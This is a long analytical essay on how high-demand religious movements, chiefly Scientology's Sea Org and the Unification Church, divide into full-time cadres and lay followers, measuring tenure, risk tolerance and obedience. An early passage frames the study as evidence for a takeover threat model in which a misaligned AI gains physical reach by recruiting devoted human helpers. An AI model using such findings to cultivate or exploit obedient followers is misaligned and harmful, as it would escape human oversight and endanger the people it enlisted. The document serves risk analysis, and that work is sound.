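# Full-Time Cadres and Lay Followers in High-Demand Religious Groups

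## How high-demand groups divide into full-time members and lay followers

High-demand religious groups are movements that ask their members for unusual amounts of time, money, obedience or separation from outsiders. Examples include Scientology, the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement, the Rajneesh movement, Peoples Temple and Aum Shinrikyo. Few such groups ask the same of everybody. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements*, even movements at their most intense tend to have a relatively small core of highly committed adherents and a much larger number of looser affiliates. Core members may live in the movement's dormitories and work for it full time, while affiliates keep their own jobs and homes and attend courses or services.

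A movement may have a few thousand full-time members and many times that number of loose adherents. Its leaders would most obviously rely on the full-time members, but most of them stay for only a fairly short time. How far leaders can rely on them also depends on the task, since a member willing to sell flowers in the street may not be willing to commit a crime for the leader.

AI safety researchers also have an interest in these groups. They worry, among other things, about a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a system might lack hands, a legal identity or access to a building, and could try to get these through people. If a few devoted helpers would be enough, it matters how often such devotion occurs, how long it lasts, and whether it extends to breaking the law or hurting someone. High-demand groups are among the few settings where outsiders have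 watched ordinary people serve a single authority with that devotion.

### The layers

The full-time core, or cadre, consists of members who work for the movement and are supported by it, usually living in its housing and under its orders. Lay followers take part while keeping their own income, home and outside relationships. Some cores contain a small operational circle that plans or carries out secret or illegal acts. If a dozen people in a core of a thousand commit a crime, that is only weak evidence about the other members.

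A lay follower who quits may lose friends and a hope of salvation, while a full-time member may also lose housing, an income and everyone they know nearby. This loss, called the exit cost, can be very high. Pitchford, Bader and Stark, in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, give the example of the Morrisites, an offshoot of the Mormons. Many Morrisites had recently arrived from Europe and knew nobody outside the group. The group did not let leavers take any property and often threatened them with violent death. It lost only a few dissenters, despite numerous failed prophecies.

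Sociologists have drawn the line between committed and casual in several places. Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge sorted whole organisations by how much they involve people, and the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society sets out their three types:

1. An audience cult has almost no formal organisation, because its participants are consumers who commit to nothing much.
2. A client cult has fairly well-organised providers of some spiritual service. The clients are less organised, and belong at most to loose networks through which the services change hands.
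3. A cult movement tries to meet all of its adherents' spiritual needs.

The third type, the cult movement, covers both a resident monk and somebody who comes once a week, because these movements vary a great deal in how much time and energy people give them. One organisation can also be a client cult for the people who buy its courses and a cult movement for the people who staff its offices. Lofland and Richardson's later scale is finer, with six levels ordered by how far people share a collective life: clinic, congregation, work collective, household collective, corps and colony. Its middle levels have room for people who don't fit well as either full-time members or lay followers, such as a member who shares a house with other believers but works for an outside employer.

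In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) classified converts to a small millenarian group by how they showed their commitment. They observed the group on the American West Coast from early 1962 and gave it a false name. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, identify it as the early American following of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts. Most showed their loyalty by giving time, energy and money. Four people had only professed belief, yet every core member accepted them as sincere. Lofland and Stark called such people "verbal converts" and those who showed commitment in deeds "total converts".

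Lofland and Stark's model has seven conditions. The first six are enough for verbal conversion: a person feels lasting tension, sees problems in religious terms, becomes a religious seeker, meets the group at a turning point in life, forms a bond with a member, and has no outside ties strong enough to prevent conversion. The seventh is intensive interaction, meaning daily or even hourly contact with total converts. Only this last condition produces a "deployable agent", a member whom the organisation can send anywhere and give any task. Lofland and Stark took the term from Philip Selznick. His book *The organizational weapon* (1960) analysed Bolshevik parties and the front organisations they manipulated, another case of a disciplined body with a looser periphery.

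One convert's story illustrates the seventh step. A woman who had come to take the doctrine seriously kept her private apartment, and members pressed her for about 11 months before she moved into the communal house. Within two months she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she then returned to Germany as a missionary. Believers who never had this close contact remained what Lofland and Stark called "partisan spectators".

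Many of the total converts did not work full-time for the movement. They typically held menial jobs outside it and paid their wages into a common treasury, which supported one full-time leader. Because they shared a house and pooled their money, they were at the group's disposal even though they worked for outside employers.

It is uncertain whether moving in made the difference. All 15 converts on whom Lofland and Stark had full information fitted the model, but the people who agreed to move in may already have been the readiest to give everything. This would be a selection effect, in which layers differ because different people enter or remain, not because the layer changed them. One woman's 11 months of reluctance count against this reading, but only in her case. Pitchford and colleagues, including Stark, concede that the original study collected far too little information on people who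 spent time with the group and never joined, so it could not test its explanation thoroughly. Breschel reports in an encyclopedia entry on Lofland that he later maintained the model was an example for one movement and was not meant to be applied more widely.

*The Road to Total Freedom* (Wallis, 1976) traces a similar transition in Scientology, which grew out of L. Ron Hubbard's lay psychotherapy, Dianetics. The early Dianetics following was loose. Hubbard's central organisations had few means of enforcing commands, and people drifted away when they lost interest, solved their problems or found a new enthusiasm. Only a small minority accepted Hubbard's authority over doctrine. Scientology was a much tighter organisation, and Wallis titled his chapter on the member's career "From Casual Client to Deployable Agent".

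A Scientology client buys a course for his own purpose, such as relief from a personal problem. If he stays and becomes a follower, training gradually replaces that purpose with goals that the leaders permit or prefer. The last stage of this process is the deployable agent. In Lofland and Stark's model, moving into the communal house is something like a threshold, whereas a Scientologist can progress one course at a time.

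Organisations can sometimes deploy lay followers too. *Scientology's Recruitment Policies Targeting Celebrities* (2020) describes how Scientology gives a special status to celebrities who go through intensive training, then uses them as deployable agents to proselytise. A film star with a career and a house is hardly a full-time member in the sense used here, but Scientology can still deploy the star for a narrow kind of task.

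### Three yardsticks

"Reliable" therefore has to break up into things that an observer could check. Three will do: tenure, risk tolerance and obedience.

Tenure is how long a person stays in a given layer, from entry to exit. It can be measured by the years that present members have served or by the share of an entering group that remains after a fixed time, and the two measures can give very different impressions. If 100 people join a movement every year, and 90 of them stay one year while 10 stay twenty, the movement will eventually contain 90 short-stayers and 200 long-stayers (10 a year for twenty years). More than two thirds of its members will be long-stayers, although nine out of ten recruits leave after a year. A leader who wants to know how long the next recruit is likely to stay needs the second figure, because the first describes only current members.

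Members who leave the full-time core may remain in the movement as lay followers. A resident who moves out, finds a job and still attends services has ended a full-time tenure and begun a lay one. Lay tenure is harder to measure, because people who drift away seldom have a clear leaving date.

Risk tolerance is the legal, bodily and financial risk that a member accepts for the movement. Observable signs include arrests and prosecutions, dangerous fasts or refused medical care, and savings or wages handed over. These are evidence of risk tolerance only if the member could see the risk. Carrying a parcel without knowing what is in it shows trust, but not how much danger the member would accept. If leaders never ask lay followers to break the law, their clean records are weak evidence that they would have refused.

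Obedience is compliance with orders that demand a sacrifice, including orders to harm. To measure it, one needs to know what the order was, what the member had to sacrifice, how many people received it, and how many refused. Accounts of movements usually describe the order and the sacrifice but leave out the refusals. Beckford's (1978) *Cults and Cures*, a study of a movement under the pseudonym "Unity Cult", shows how thoroughly a full-time group can organise ordinary compliance. Every working party had a clear leader, reprimands were common, and members worked long hours with little say in what they did or how. Many former members told Beckford they had gone along willingly and enjoyed the challenge.

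Obedience is hard to judge when members enjoy a hard task, because complying is less of a sacrifice for them than it would seem to an outsider. A member's willingness to sell literature door to door for fourteen hours also doesn't show that he would injure a stranger. Obedience to orders to work, to give up money or family, and to harm people should therefore be counted separately, whatever reasons full-time members have for obeying.

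### Problems with the evidence

The terms for these groups are disputed. Pitchford and colleagues recommend using "church" for a conventional religious organisation, "sect" for a deviant one with traditional beliefs and practices, and "cult" for a deviant one with novel beliefs and practices. "Deviant" here means out of step with the norms of the surrounding society, so the Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France. The popular press applies "cult" to almost any group outside the largest denominations, usually as an accusation. Arweck's *Researching New Religious Movements* treats "sect", "cult" and "brainwashing" as terms that are inherently difficult to use objectively.

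Both uses of "cult" are poorly suited to comparing full-time members with lay followers, because neither measures how much a group asks of its members. A cult in the sociologists' sense can be quite undemanding. "High-demand group" at least refers to the relevant property. "Brainwashing" is worse, because it presupposes an explanation for members' obedience. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, most social scientists reject coercive models as an adequate explanation of why people join.

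Membership figures are often badly inflated. A movement gains standing from a large total, and it can reach one by counting everyone who ever took a course. Opponents and the public exaggerate the figures too. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls the widespread belief that tens or even hundreds of thousands of Unification Church members were in Britain. When she said on the radio that there were fewer than 150, many indignant listeners contacted the station. One of them, the chair of a group that opposed the movement, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker replied that both claims could be true, because people left so quickly.

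Such errors distort any comparison between layers. If a movement overstates its lay following tenfold, the share of lay followers who went to prison for it, or who stayed ten years, will look like a tenth of what it was. There may be no list at all of the loosest adherents. Bainbridge and Stark (1980) mapped this outer fringe in *Client and Audience Cults in America* using directories, *Fate* magazine, initiation records of Transcendental Meditation, classified telephone directories and a Gallup poll. Sources like these can show where interest is high, but not how long people stayed or what they would have done if asked.

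Testimony has its own biases. Barker found that members stressed the good points of their movements, opponents picked out the bad, and the media focused on the sensational. Time in the movement also reshapes memory. Converts' accounts of joining tend to follow the group's doctrine, emphasizing a search for truth and leaving out the friend who introduced them. Wallis drew on more than eighty interviews without a random sample, and many of his informants were openly hostile to Scientology. He replied to critics that this showed only that his information might be biased, and that he could check informants against one another and against documents. That reply is fair for events and policies but weaker for proportions, such as how many members disobeyed, because the number depends on who happened to talk. People who took one course and lost interest also have little reason to seek out a sociologist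 or write a memoir, so the record probably contains more about core members than about lay followers.

Researchers who want a better sample than volunteers usually need the movement's permission. Barker negotiated for about two years before she could study the Unification Church with independent funding and a full British membership list, from which she drew interviewees at random, though the movement withheld complete names. She also followed more than a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in 1979, so she could report what happened to entrants as well as to those who stayed. Few studies of any movement start with a list of entrants like this.

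Westbrook notes in *L. Ron Hubbard and Scientology Studies* that some of Wallis's fieldwork was covert. Facing a church with a long record of litigation, Wallis showed it his manuscript and negotiated over the text for months. He changed "obsessed" to "preoccupied" in a passage on Hubbard and communism, and cut a comparison with the Nazi party and the SS. The edits he describes affect tone, and he disclosed them, so they do little to weaken his account of how members advanced.

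The best-documented cases are unrepresentative, because researchers have concentrated on the largest and most controversial movements, mostly in North America and western Europe. They have also usually studied each movement only once. Movements change quickly in their early years, so a count of residents from one year may not be comparable with a count of lay followers from another.

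## Scientology: the Sea Org, local staff and paying members

Scientology sorts its adherents more formally than most movements do, because members of its two inner groups sign a pledge to serve for a stated term. Members of the Sea Organization, or Sea Org, pledge a billion years, and staff at local churches usually pledge two and a half or five. Other members pay for books, courses and counselling but make no pledge of service.

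### Three layers

The Sea Org began in 1967 aboard a small fleet of ships, a year after Hubbard resigned as administrative head of the Church. Most of the followers who joined him at sea had no experience of ships and had to learn navigation, engine repair and cooking as they went. In 1971 the Sea Org took over running the Church's national and continental offices, and in 1975 it moved ashore to Clearwater, Florida. Since a reorganisation in the early 1980s, its members have held every policy and administrative post above the local church. They also run the centres that deliver the most advanced courses, including the *Freewinds*, a ship in the Caribbean.

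Single Sea Org members live in dormitories and married couples in modest apartments, and members take most meals together. They may marry only other members. According to the American appeal judge O’Scannlain (2012) in *Claire Headley v. Church of Scientology Internat*, they may not have children because the Church may at any moment send them anywhere in the world indefinitely. A member who wants a child has to leave the order but can still work for the Church.

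Local staff receive a wage for running a church or mission in their own city. *Church of Scientology Accused of 'Targeting Children as Young as 13'* (RadarOnline, 2026) summarises the findings of a Times reporter who went undercover at the Church's Edinburgh centre, which had 25 staff. In one week in January, the best-paid earned about $337 and some earned as little as $84. Amir Essalhi, a former senior staff member, said he worked 100 hours a week and had to drop out of school at 18 as a result. If he is right, some local staff work as many hours as Sea Org members, and they fall somewhere between full-time members and lay followers. Some staff outside the Sea Org have also taken legal risks. Around 1980, American courts convicted senior officials of the Guardian's Office, a separate agency within the Church, over the infiltration of government offices and the copying of their files.

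Paying members advance through a long series of levels, mostly by auditing, a form of one-to-one counselling in which the auditor uses a device called an E-meter. They aim first for a state called "Clear" and then for the secret "Operating Thetan" levels. Members can join the Sea Org at any level. Someone who joins early may work at a desk for years and never learn to audit, and crew on the ship *Freewinds* may be at a lower spiritual level than the paying customers they serve.

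### From the recruitment meeting to a posting

Recruitment into the Sea Org usually starts at a meeting in a Church building, where a representative describes the order's work. Most of the audience have already read about it in leaflets and Church magazines. The representative then invites anyone interested to sign the billion-year contract, a short document in which they offer to work for the Sea Org, go where it sends them and follow its rules. This is close to a written promise to become what Lofland and Stark called a deployable agent. The billion-year term reflects the belief that a person lives many lives.

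Recruits do not have to leave as soon as they sign. They first resolve anything that prevents them from going, and those who already work at a local church must finish their tasks there. Some have waited three years before taking the next step, and one waited six.

Sea Org recruits move to a large base in Los Angeles, Clearwater, Copenhagen or East Grinstead in England for the order's induction programme, the Estates Project Force. It takes between two weeks and several months, depending on how fast the recruit studies. Recruits follow a strict daily schedule of physical work and lessons on the order's rules, including lectures that Hubbard gave to the first crew in 1969. The programme is partly meant to filter out people with a superficial commitment before the Church spends money on training them.

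At the end, the recruit decides again whether to go on, and Church staff decide whether to accept them. O'Scannlain mentions a fitness exam and a certificate at this stage. New members then swear to a code of eighteen clauses, including a promise to carry out "Command Intention", the policies of the organisation's upper levels. They repeat the oath every August. Members get a place to live and a post, such as translating texts, writing legal briefs or assembling E-meters, only after they first take the oath. A member who later wants a different post must first find a replacement.

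A hesitant recruit therefore has several chances to drop out before reaching a post. Some of the difference between the Sea Org and other Scientologists must be a selection effect, because these stages remove people who would not have tolerated the life. This selection probably works less well on children who grew up in the movement and whose families expect them to join.

### The size of the core

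J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of religion who visited Sea Org bases in 2000, put the order at about 7,000 members. In 2014 The Underground Bunker, a critical news site run by the journalist Tony Ortega, published a recruiting flier that gave the figure as "over 6,500", while the Church's website gave 5,000. Mike Rinder, once the Church's spokesman, and Chris Shelton, who had seen enrolment data while in the Sea Org, also told Ortega's site that the order had 5,000 members. Rinder put the total number of Scientologists at 30,000, which would mean that one in six belonged to the Sea Org.

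A Church spokesman claimed 15 million members in 1969, and later officials claimed between 6 and 12 million. If the Church had 12 million members, the 5,000 in the Sea Org would be one in 2,400, which is hard to believe of a movement that presses its members, and especially their children, to join the Sea Org. Heber Jentzsch, the Church's nominal president, testified under oath in the late 1990s that the millions included everyone who had bought a book or taken a class since 1950. A total counted this way cannot fall, even if the number of active members does.

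Censuses are a better check because they count individuals. They counted 2,163 Scientologists in Australia and 1,781 in England, both of which have Sea Org bases. Reporters often cite an American survey that found 55,000 Scientologists in 2001 and 25,000 in 2008, but one of its researchers conceded that any figure below 325,000 is a guess.

More recent figures show the same gap between claims and estimates. In 2020 a Church magazine advertised one Sea Org member for every 1,181,818 people on Earth, or about 6,600 members. Ortega (2026), in *Scientology once again inadvertently reveals its tiny size*, discusses a Church video in which a staff member puts the Sea Org at "less than 10,000" and local staff at "tens of thousands". Ortega estimates that the Sea Org has 3,000 to 5,000 members and that there are about 20,000 Scientologists in all, which would make the core 15% to 25% of the movement.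 If he is roughly right about the total, the claim about local staff must be false. Alex Barnes-Ross, a former London staff member, thinks the total is nearer 10,000, in which case the core could be 30% to 50%.

The Sea Org's share of all Scientologists can rise even as the Sea Org shrinks. Suppose it had 5,000 members in 2014 and 4,000 in 2026, the middle of Ortega's range, while the total number of Scientologists fell from 30,000 to 20,000. The Sea Org would have lost 20% of its members, but everyone else would have gone from 25,000 to 16,000, a loss of 36%. The Sea Org's share would therefore have risen from a sixth to a fifth.

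Paying members are plausibly leaving faster than Sea Org members, since they can leave by not buying the next course. This would raise the Sea Org's share of the membership, as does recruiting paying members into it. But these estimates are too rough to establish a trend, and if the Sea Org has only 3,000 members, its share has fallen slightly since 2014.

### The Rehabilitation Project Force

Since January 1974 the Sea Org has run the Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF), a programme for members who fail badly. Typical reasons for assignment are prolonged poor work, an affair or theft of Church money. By the Church's account, the offender can choose between the RPF and leaving the order. Participants sleep and eat apart from other members. They do eight hours of physical work six days a week, mostly on Church buildings, and spend five hours a day studying and auditing each other in pairs.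 The pair must finish together, so a slow partner delays the other. A stay lasts at least a year, and some people have stayed for three.

About 350 of the order's 7,000 members, or 5%, were in the programme in 2000. The risk over a career was much higher. If the average stay was eighteen months, roughly 230 people entered each year, or about one member in thirty. Assuming that everyone ran the same risk, about three in ten would have gone through it over ten years of service. Although the group was highly committed, its leaders evidently found serious fault with many of its members.

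Stephen Kent, a professor at the University of Alberta, considers the programme coercive. His *Brainwashing in Scientology’s Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)* (1997) uses accounts from 20 people who had been through it and nine who had seen it. He found that every account from outside the Church included forcible confinement, physical maltreatment, social maltreatment, intensive study of doctrine and forced confession. Jay Hurwitz, who entered an RPF near Gilman Hot Springs, California, in 1982 with eighteen other senior staff, said that he and others spent the first five days locked up under guard.

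Scholars who rejected the term "brainwashing" had said that it could apply only where a group locked people up and mistreated them without their informed consent. Kent argued that the RPF met this test. He thought the scholars had missed this because they were studying how movements win converts, whereas the RPF is used on existing members.

In *Scientology and the European Human Rights Debate*, Kent (2003) added newer evidence from Pierre Collignon, a Danish reporter who had read the then-current rules. Participants could not see their families, leave the buildings alone or drive a car. They had to run instead of walk, and received a quarter of their normal pay. One German member, who had not seen his wife during his eighteen months in the programme, told Collignon that this was "part of the game".

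Melton compared the RPF with monastic discipline. Under the Rule of St Benedict, a disobedient monk gets two private warnings, then a public rebuke, then excommunication, and finally corporal punishment if he still resists. Melton thought the RPF was in one respect more generous than the Catholic and Buddhist systems, because it lets people redeem offences that would otherwise lead to expulsion. He found no locks keeping participants in, and noted that several former members had walked away from the RPF in Clearwater. He made an exception for the rural site at Gilman Hot Springs, where anyone leaving would face a long walk to the next town. He accepted that some individuals had suffered from abuses of authority, but saw no general pattern of abuse.

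Kent replied that the Sea Org's early documents are about management and make no religious claims. In a 1970 memo Hubbard told its members, "We are a management company". This weakens the idea that the order began as a monastery, but it doesn't settle how the RPF treats people, since either can be harsh. The family rules are a bigger problem for Melton, because many people in the RPF have spouses and children they can be kept from, and celibate monks do not.

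Each scholar's sources lean towards his conclusion. Kent relied on people who had left, and chose not to interview active Scientologists who had been in the RPF because he feared the Church would punish them for any criticism. Melton interviewed more than a dozen people then in the programme and eight graduates who were still in the Sea Org. According to Kent, graduates must write or sign a statement praising the RPF before they leave it. But their descriptions overlap a good deal, and both include long physical labour, confession, isolation and separation from spouses for a year or more.

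Melton and Kent disagree about whether members could refuse. If members were free to leave, as Melton says, then they accepted a year of labour and isolation just to stay in the order, which would be strong evidence of devotion. If guards kept them in, their compliance tells us much less about what they were willing to do. The answer may differ by place and decade, and Kent's accounts of confinement come mostly from the early 1980s.

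### The Headley case and later lawsuits

Marc and Claire Headley grew up in Scientology and joined the Sea Org as teenagers, Marc in 1989 and Claire in 1991. They served mostly at Gold Base, the Church's headquarters at Gilman Hot Springs, and left in 2005. In 2009 they sued under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, which makes it a crime to obtain labour by force, serious harm, threats or a scheme that makes people fear such harm. Serious harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The case concerned life in the Sea Org generally, and Judge O'Scannlain's opinion never mentions the Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF).

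According to the opinion, the Headleys each worked more than 100 hours a week for board and a $50 stipend. The Church censored their mail and monitored their calls. A senior executive struck Marc twice, and another official punched him. As a punishment, Marc spent two days with hundreds of others cleaning dried excrement from a large pond by hand. Claire lived on protein bars and water for months and lost about thirty pounds. She had two abortions and testified that refusing the first would have meant manual labour and confessionals.

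The Headleys still lost. The trial court had found their claims of psychological coercion barred by the ministerial exception, a doctrine that keeps courts out of many disputes between churches and their ministers. In July 2012 the Ninth Circuit upheld the result on a narrower ground and left the constitutional question open. O'Scannlain concluded that the Church had not obtained the couple's labour through serious harm or threats, and that they had worked because they believed in the mission and enjoyed their jobs. They lived off the base, had vehicles and phones, and travelled often. Each left at the first attempt, Claire during an escorted trip to an optometrist. Leaving might have meant losing contact with family and friends, but O'Scannlain held that shunning by a church is a legitimate consequence of leaving it and not "serious harm" under the Act.

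The court did not decide whether the Headleys had suffered other wrongs. O'Scannlain remarked that claims such as assault, battery or false imprisonment might have fitted the evidence better, and the couple had dropped their minimum-wage claims. According to Infinite Complacency's *Reviewing the Headley ruling* (2012), Barry Van Sickle, the lawyer who filed the suits, thought the court was wrong but did not think the ruling left the Church free to commit abuse in future.

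The Headleys' case supports Melton's claim that people could leave, at least for members with a car and a home outside the base. It fits poorly with his finding that abuse was not a common element, because the record included evidence of beatings and punishments that the court did not reject. The case does little to challenge Kent's account of the RPF, because the Headleys had much more freedom than the people he described.

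O'Scannlain also thought the harsh rules had driven the Headleys out rather than kept them at work, which suggests a limit to how far the Sea Org could push its members. Marc left after hearing that he was under investigation for embezzlement and might face manual labour. Claire pleaded for her position and considered divorcing Marc to keep it, but left after the Church held to its marriage policy. Both had obeyed for well over a decade, through worse treatment than many people would accept, before leaving within weeks of each other.

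A later suit alleges conditions closer to confinement. Gawain Baxter, his wife Laura and Valeska Paris sued over their time in the Sea Org as children and teenagers. According to Frank Report's *Three Ex- Sea Org Members Sue Scientology, Neil Glazer Is Attorney*, Baxter says he joined at six, worked five to ten unpaid hours a day, and later served on the *Freewinds*, where officers held his identity papers. He says they once ordered him to clean the inside of fuel tanks without a respirator. A child on a ship without papers has far fewer chances to leave than the Headleys had, so a court might reach a different result under the "by means of" test.

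No court has tried these claims, because judges sent the suit to the Church's own religious arbitration. In May 2026 a federal judge in Florida declined to reopen it until the arbitration ends (Minsky, 2026, *Ex-Scientologists Can't Get Stay Lifted In Trafficking Suit*). Valerie Haney, another former member, was also sent to arbitration. By March 2026 she had completed 15 days of it and was waiting for word (The Underground Bunker, *Is this the Scientology video that finally gets you to sign*).

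### How long people stay

Nobody seems to have followed a group of Sea Org recruits from entry to exit, so the typical length of service is uncertain. In the known cases, members served for more than a decade. Marc Headley served about 15 years and Claire Headley about 14. Chris and Christie Collbran, recruited as teenagers, left after 13 years, according to The Immanent Frame's *The New York Times reports on abuse allegations*. These cases probably overstate the average, since people who leave early seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

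Marc Headley testified that hundreds of people left the Sea Org without permission during his 15 years there. Even 900 such departures would average only 60 a year, or 1% of an order of 6,000. This rate is a minimum, because he could count only the departures he knew about and it excludes everyone who left through the official procedure.

The procedure for leaving the Sea Org, called "routing out", takes weeks or months. The member fills in a form and usually goes through an ethics programme, doing chores in the meantime, but remains a Scientologist in good standing and can continue as a paying member. Leaving without routing out is called "blowing". The Sea Org has sent out search parties, known as blow drills, to find people who have blown and persuade them to return. One witness who went on every blow drill from 1996 to 2003 recalled only one that even arguably involved physical force.

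The penalties for leaving are mostly social and financial. The Collbrans said they had to sign false confessions and pay thousands of dollars for past courses and counselling. The Church may declare someone who leaves without authorization a "suppressive person", and Scientologist relatives may then cut contact. The Underground Bunker reported in March 2026 that Claire Headley had not seen her mother for nearly 15 years. Rinder died in 2025 after more than 20 years without seeing his son and daughter.

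Local staff formally commit for a much shorter time than Sea Org members, and some leave before their term ends. Essalhi worked in Edinburgh from 2024 to early 2026, less than the two and a half years of the shorter pledge. He says the centre cannot find enough staff among outsiders, so it turns to relatives of existing members. In Mother Jones' *Scientology's extremely online pivot to video* (2026), Ortega also says that recruiting has become very hard and describes the cheerful TikTok videos by young staff as part of the response.

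According to *Scientology offers proof it's taking over the world* (Ortega, 2026), the Church's leader, David Miscavige, announced a new focus on members' children in 2026. Four of the 25 staff in Edinburgh were under 16. Essalhi said several were reluctant and agreed only after a series of meetings with senior executives from the United States.

Some members grew up in Scientology, which makes it harder to compare tenure between the Sea Org, local staff and paying members. Adult recruits can go back to a previous job and to friends outside. Claire Headley, who was raised in the movement, said she had no outside contacts or money and did not know where to go. Long service by people like her may reflect their upbringing as much as anything the Sea Org did to them. A fourteen-year-old who pledges five years at her parents' church will be nineteen when the pledge ends, and may never have worked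 anywhere else.

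## The Unification Church: mobile fundraising teams, centre residents and home members

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954, and his missionaries reached the West at the end of the 1950s. By 1970 they had perhaps a couple of hundred converts there. The church became widely known only after Moon settled in the United States in the early 1970s and toured the country giving speeches. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) describes the Western converts as disproportionately young, white, middle-class and well educated. In 1979 Barker asked 425 members when they had first accepted that Moon was the Messiah. Three said they were still unsure, and nobody said they did not believe it.

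In the 1970s, a convert could become a full-time member by moving into a church centre and working for Moon all day, or could live at home and take part from there.

### Centres and fundraising teams

Full-time members lived communally and spent most of their waking hours raising money or looking for recruits. Many joined a mobile fundraising team, which travelled to sell candles, flowers and literature in public places or ask for donations. According to Barker, team members sometimes worked sixteen hours a day or more, and some may have lived like this for ten years or longer. American fundraisers quite commonly averaged nearly $1,000 a week.

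Time reported in 2024 that the American church was taking in about $8 million a year by 1974. Only about 150 members, each raising $1,000 a week all year, could have raised all of it.

Lillian Holdhus, who grew up in the church in Norway, told Time how her team set its targets in the 2010s. She spent three months in a van with eight other teenagers, selling greetings cards and candles door to door in Italy, Slovenia and Germany. Every morning each of them had to name a goal higher than the previous day's. In the evening they counted their takings in front of the group, and those who had collected least were shamed. Holdhus usually made about 200 euros a day and did not think of herself as a good earner. Teams in the 1970s may have used a different system.

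American children of members still do similar fundraising, usually for a year or two after high school. According to Time, around 200 take part each year and raise over $10 million in total, or about $50,000 each. A fundraiser in the 1970s raised about the same amount in a year, though the money was worth much more then. Demian Dunkley, who heads the American church, says the programme is really about education.

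Moon and his officials could also move full-time members to other places and jobs. About 75 members went ahead of Moon on his 1972 speaking tour to drum up audiences. Hendricks, in *Evangelical, Congregational and Blessed*, recalls that six European countries each sent 20 missionaries to the United States in early 1973. Shupe and Bromley (1980), in *Reverse Missionizing*, had little doubt that the church kept a corps of members in Washington to lobby Congress, although its leaders denied this to them. Former members testified under oath that they were each assigned particular congressmen and reported every contact on a form.

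From the 1970s Moon put many full-time members to work in newspapers, fishing, restaurants and other businesses. Hendricks, a former president of the American church, thinks this is partly why it stopped growing, since members were expected to go out and find converts after an 18-hour day producing a newspaper. He also blames headquarters for taking control away from local congregations. Hostile publicity could explain some of the stagnation, and he offers no way of separating the causes. Still, his complaint suggests that a leader who can send members anywhere may use up their time and energy on projects that bring in no new members.

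Moon's authority extended to marriage. At a "matching", men gathered on one side of a room and women on the other, and Moon picked out couples, some of whom had no common language. Each couple then stepped outside to decide whether to accept, and although most did, some refused. In the 1970s Moon also expected mothers to leave their young children with minders while they went fundraising or did missionary work. Many agreed, and some later regretted it, while others refused. Barker gives no counts in either case, but her account shows that committed members sometimes refused Moon on family matters.

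Some members also put up with violence. In 1988 Cleophas Kundioni, a young member from Zimbabwe, claimed to embody Moon's dead son Heung Jin, and Moon at first endorsed the claim. Members had to confess their sins to Kundioni, who punished them harshly. He beat Bo Hi Pak, one of Moon's closest lieutenants, so badly that Pak went to hospital. Moon eventually announced that his son's spirit had returned to the spirit world. The episode suggests that even senior members would endure harsh treatment from someone who seemed to have Moon's authority, but it doesn't show whether they would have hurt outsiders for him.

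### Home members

Hendricks was stationed in Durham, New Hampshire, where a group of seven grew by the summer of 1973 to 21 full-time members and 19 home members, believers who did not move into the centre. The two kinds of member were almost equal in number, although high-demand movements usually have many more loose adherents than full-time members.

Evidence from one centre in one summer is limited, but national estimates suggest a similar pattern. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, Sexton (1984) puts the number of full-time American members at about 2,000. Christianity Today (1985) quotes the sociologist David Bromley's estimate of 3,500 American members in all. If both figures are roughly right, about 57% of American members were full-time. The church claimed 40,000 to 45,000 American members, which would make full-time members only about 5%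 of the total, but such claims are often inflated.

Moon later tried to reach people in their own neighbourhoods through a programme called Home Church. Missionaries settled in an area with instructions to visit 360 households, where they offered to mow the lawn, do the shopping or clean the windows. Committed members still did most of the work, and householders could accept their help without making any commitment.

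### Who joined and who left

Three studies from the 1970s and 1980s help show how people became full-time members. Barker followed roughly 1,000 workshop guests in the London area from 1979. About 90% had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and under 4% were still members two years later. Sexton's review instead reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members after two years. Its 10% figure probably includes everyone who had any further involvement, which would reconcile the two versions.

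Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, gave people a battery of tests several times during a 21-day sequence of workshops. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) he reports that 71% dropped out after the first two days, another 20% left later, and 9% joined. Those who stayed beyond the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its teaching than those who left. Those who joined were no closer to the group and no more convinced than the later dropouts, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

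Galanter's result fits Lofland and Stark's model, in which outside ties can stop a believer from converting. It also suggests a selection effect. If people with few outside ties are more likely to join, full-time members will have few friends and relatives to go back to even before the church does anything to isolate them. They might then stay longer than the later dropouts would have in the same centre.

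Beckford estimated that about 75% of British recruits left within a year and called this a revolving door. The London figures show lower losses, with nearly half of those who joined for more than a week still members after two years. The two could be consistent if Beckford also counted recruits who left within days, but his figure is best treated as an estimate. The 26 former members he interviewed tended to leave because of exhaustion, poor food, constant fundraising or harsh leaders rather than because they had stopped believing. Most had suppressed doubts for a long time, then left suddenly after something like a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness, so a team leader could easily have thought them reliable until they left.

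According to Sexton, 18% of American members admitted that they had not realised until after joining that the group was Moon's church. We can infer little from their decision to join about how much they were prepared to do for him, but more from their staying on after they found out.

### What full-time members risked

The most widespread risks were to health, schooling and long-term security. Street sellers worked very long hours and depended on whatever food and beds their leaders found. The work could also be dangerous. In 2002 an attacker sexually assaulted and murdered Jin-Joo Byrne, an 18-year-old who was selling costume jewellery for the church in an apartment building in Charlotte, North Carolina. Some converts dropped out of college to join, but others already had degrees. The church later sent some of its seminary graduates to Ivy League universities for doctorates.

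Early converts often gave the church whatever they owned and worked for little or no pay. Barker found that many reached old age without a pension or health insurance, and that some of their children resent having to support them. A 22-year-old who expected the Kingdom of Heaven on earth within a few years may not have thought about a pension, so going without one is weaker evidence of risk tolerance than it looks.

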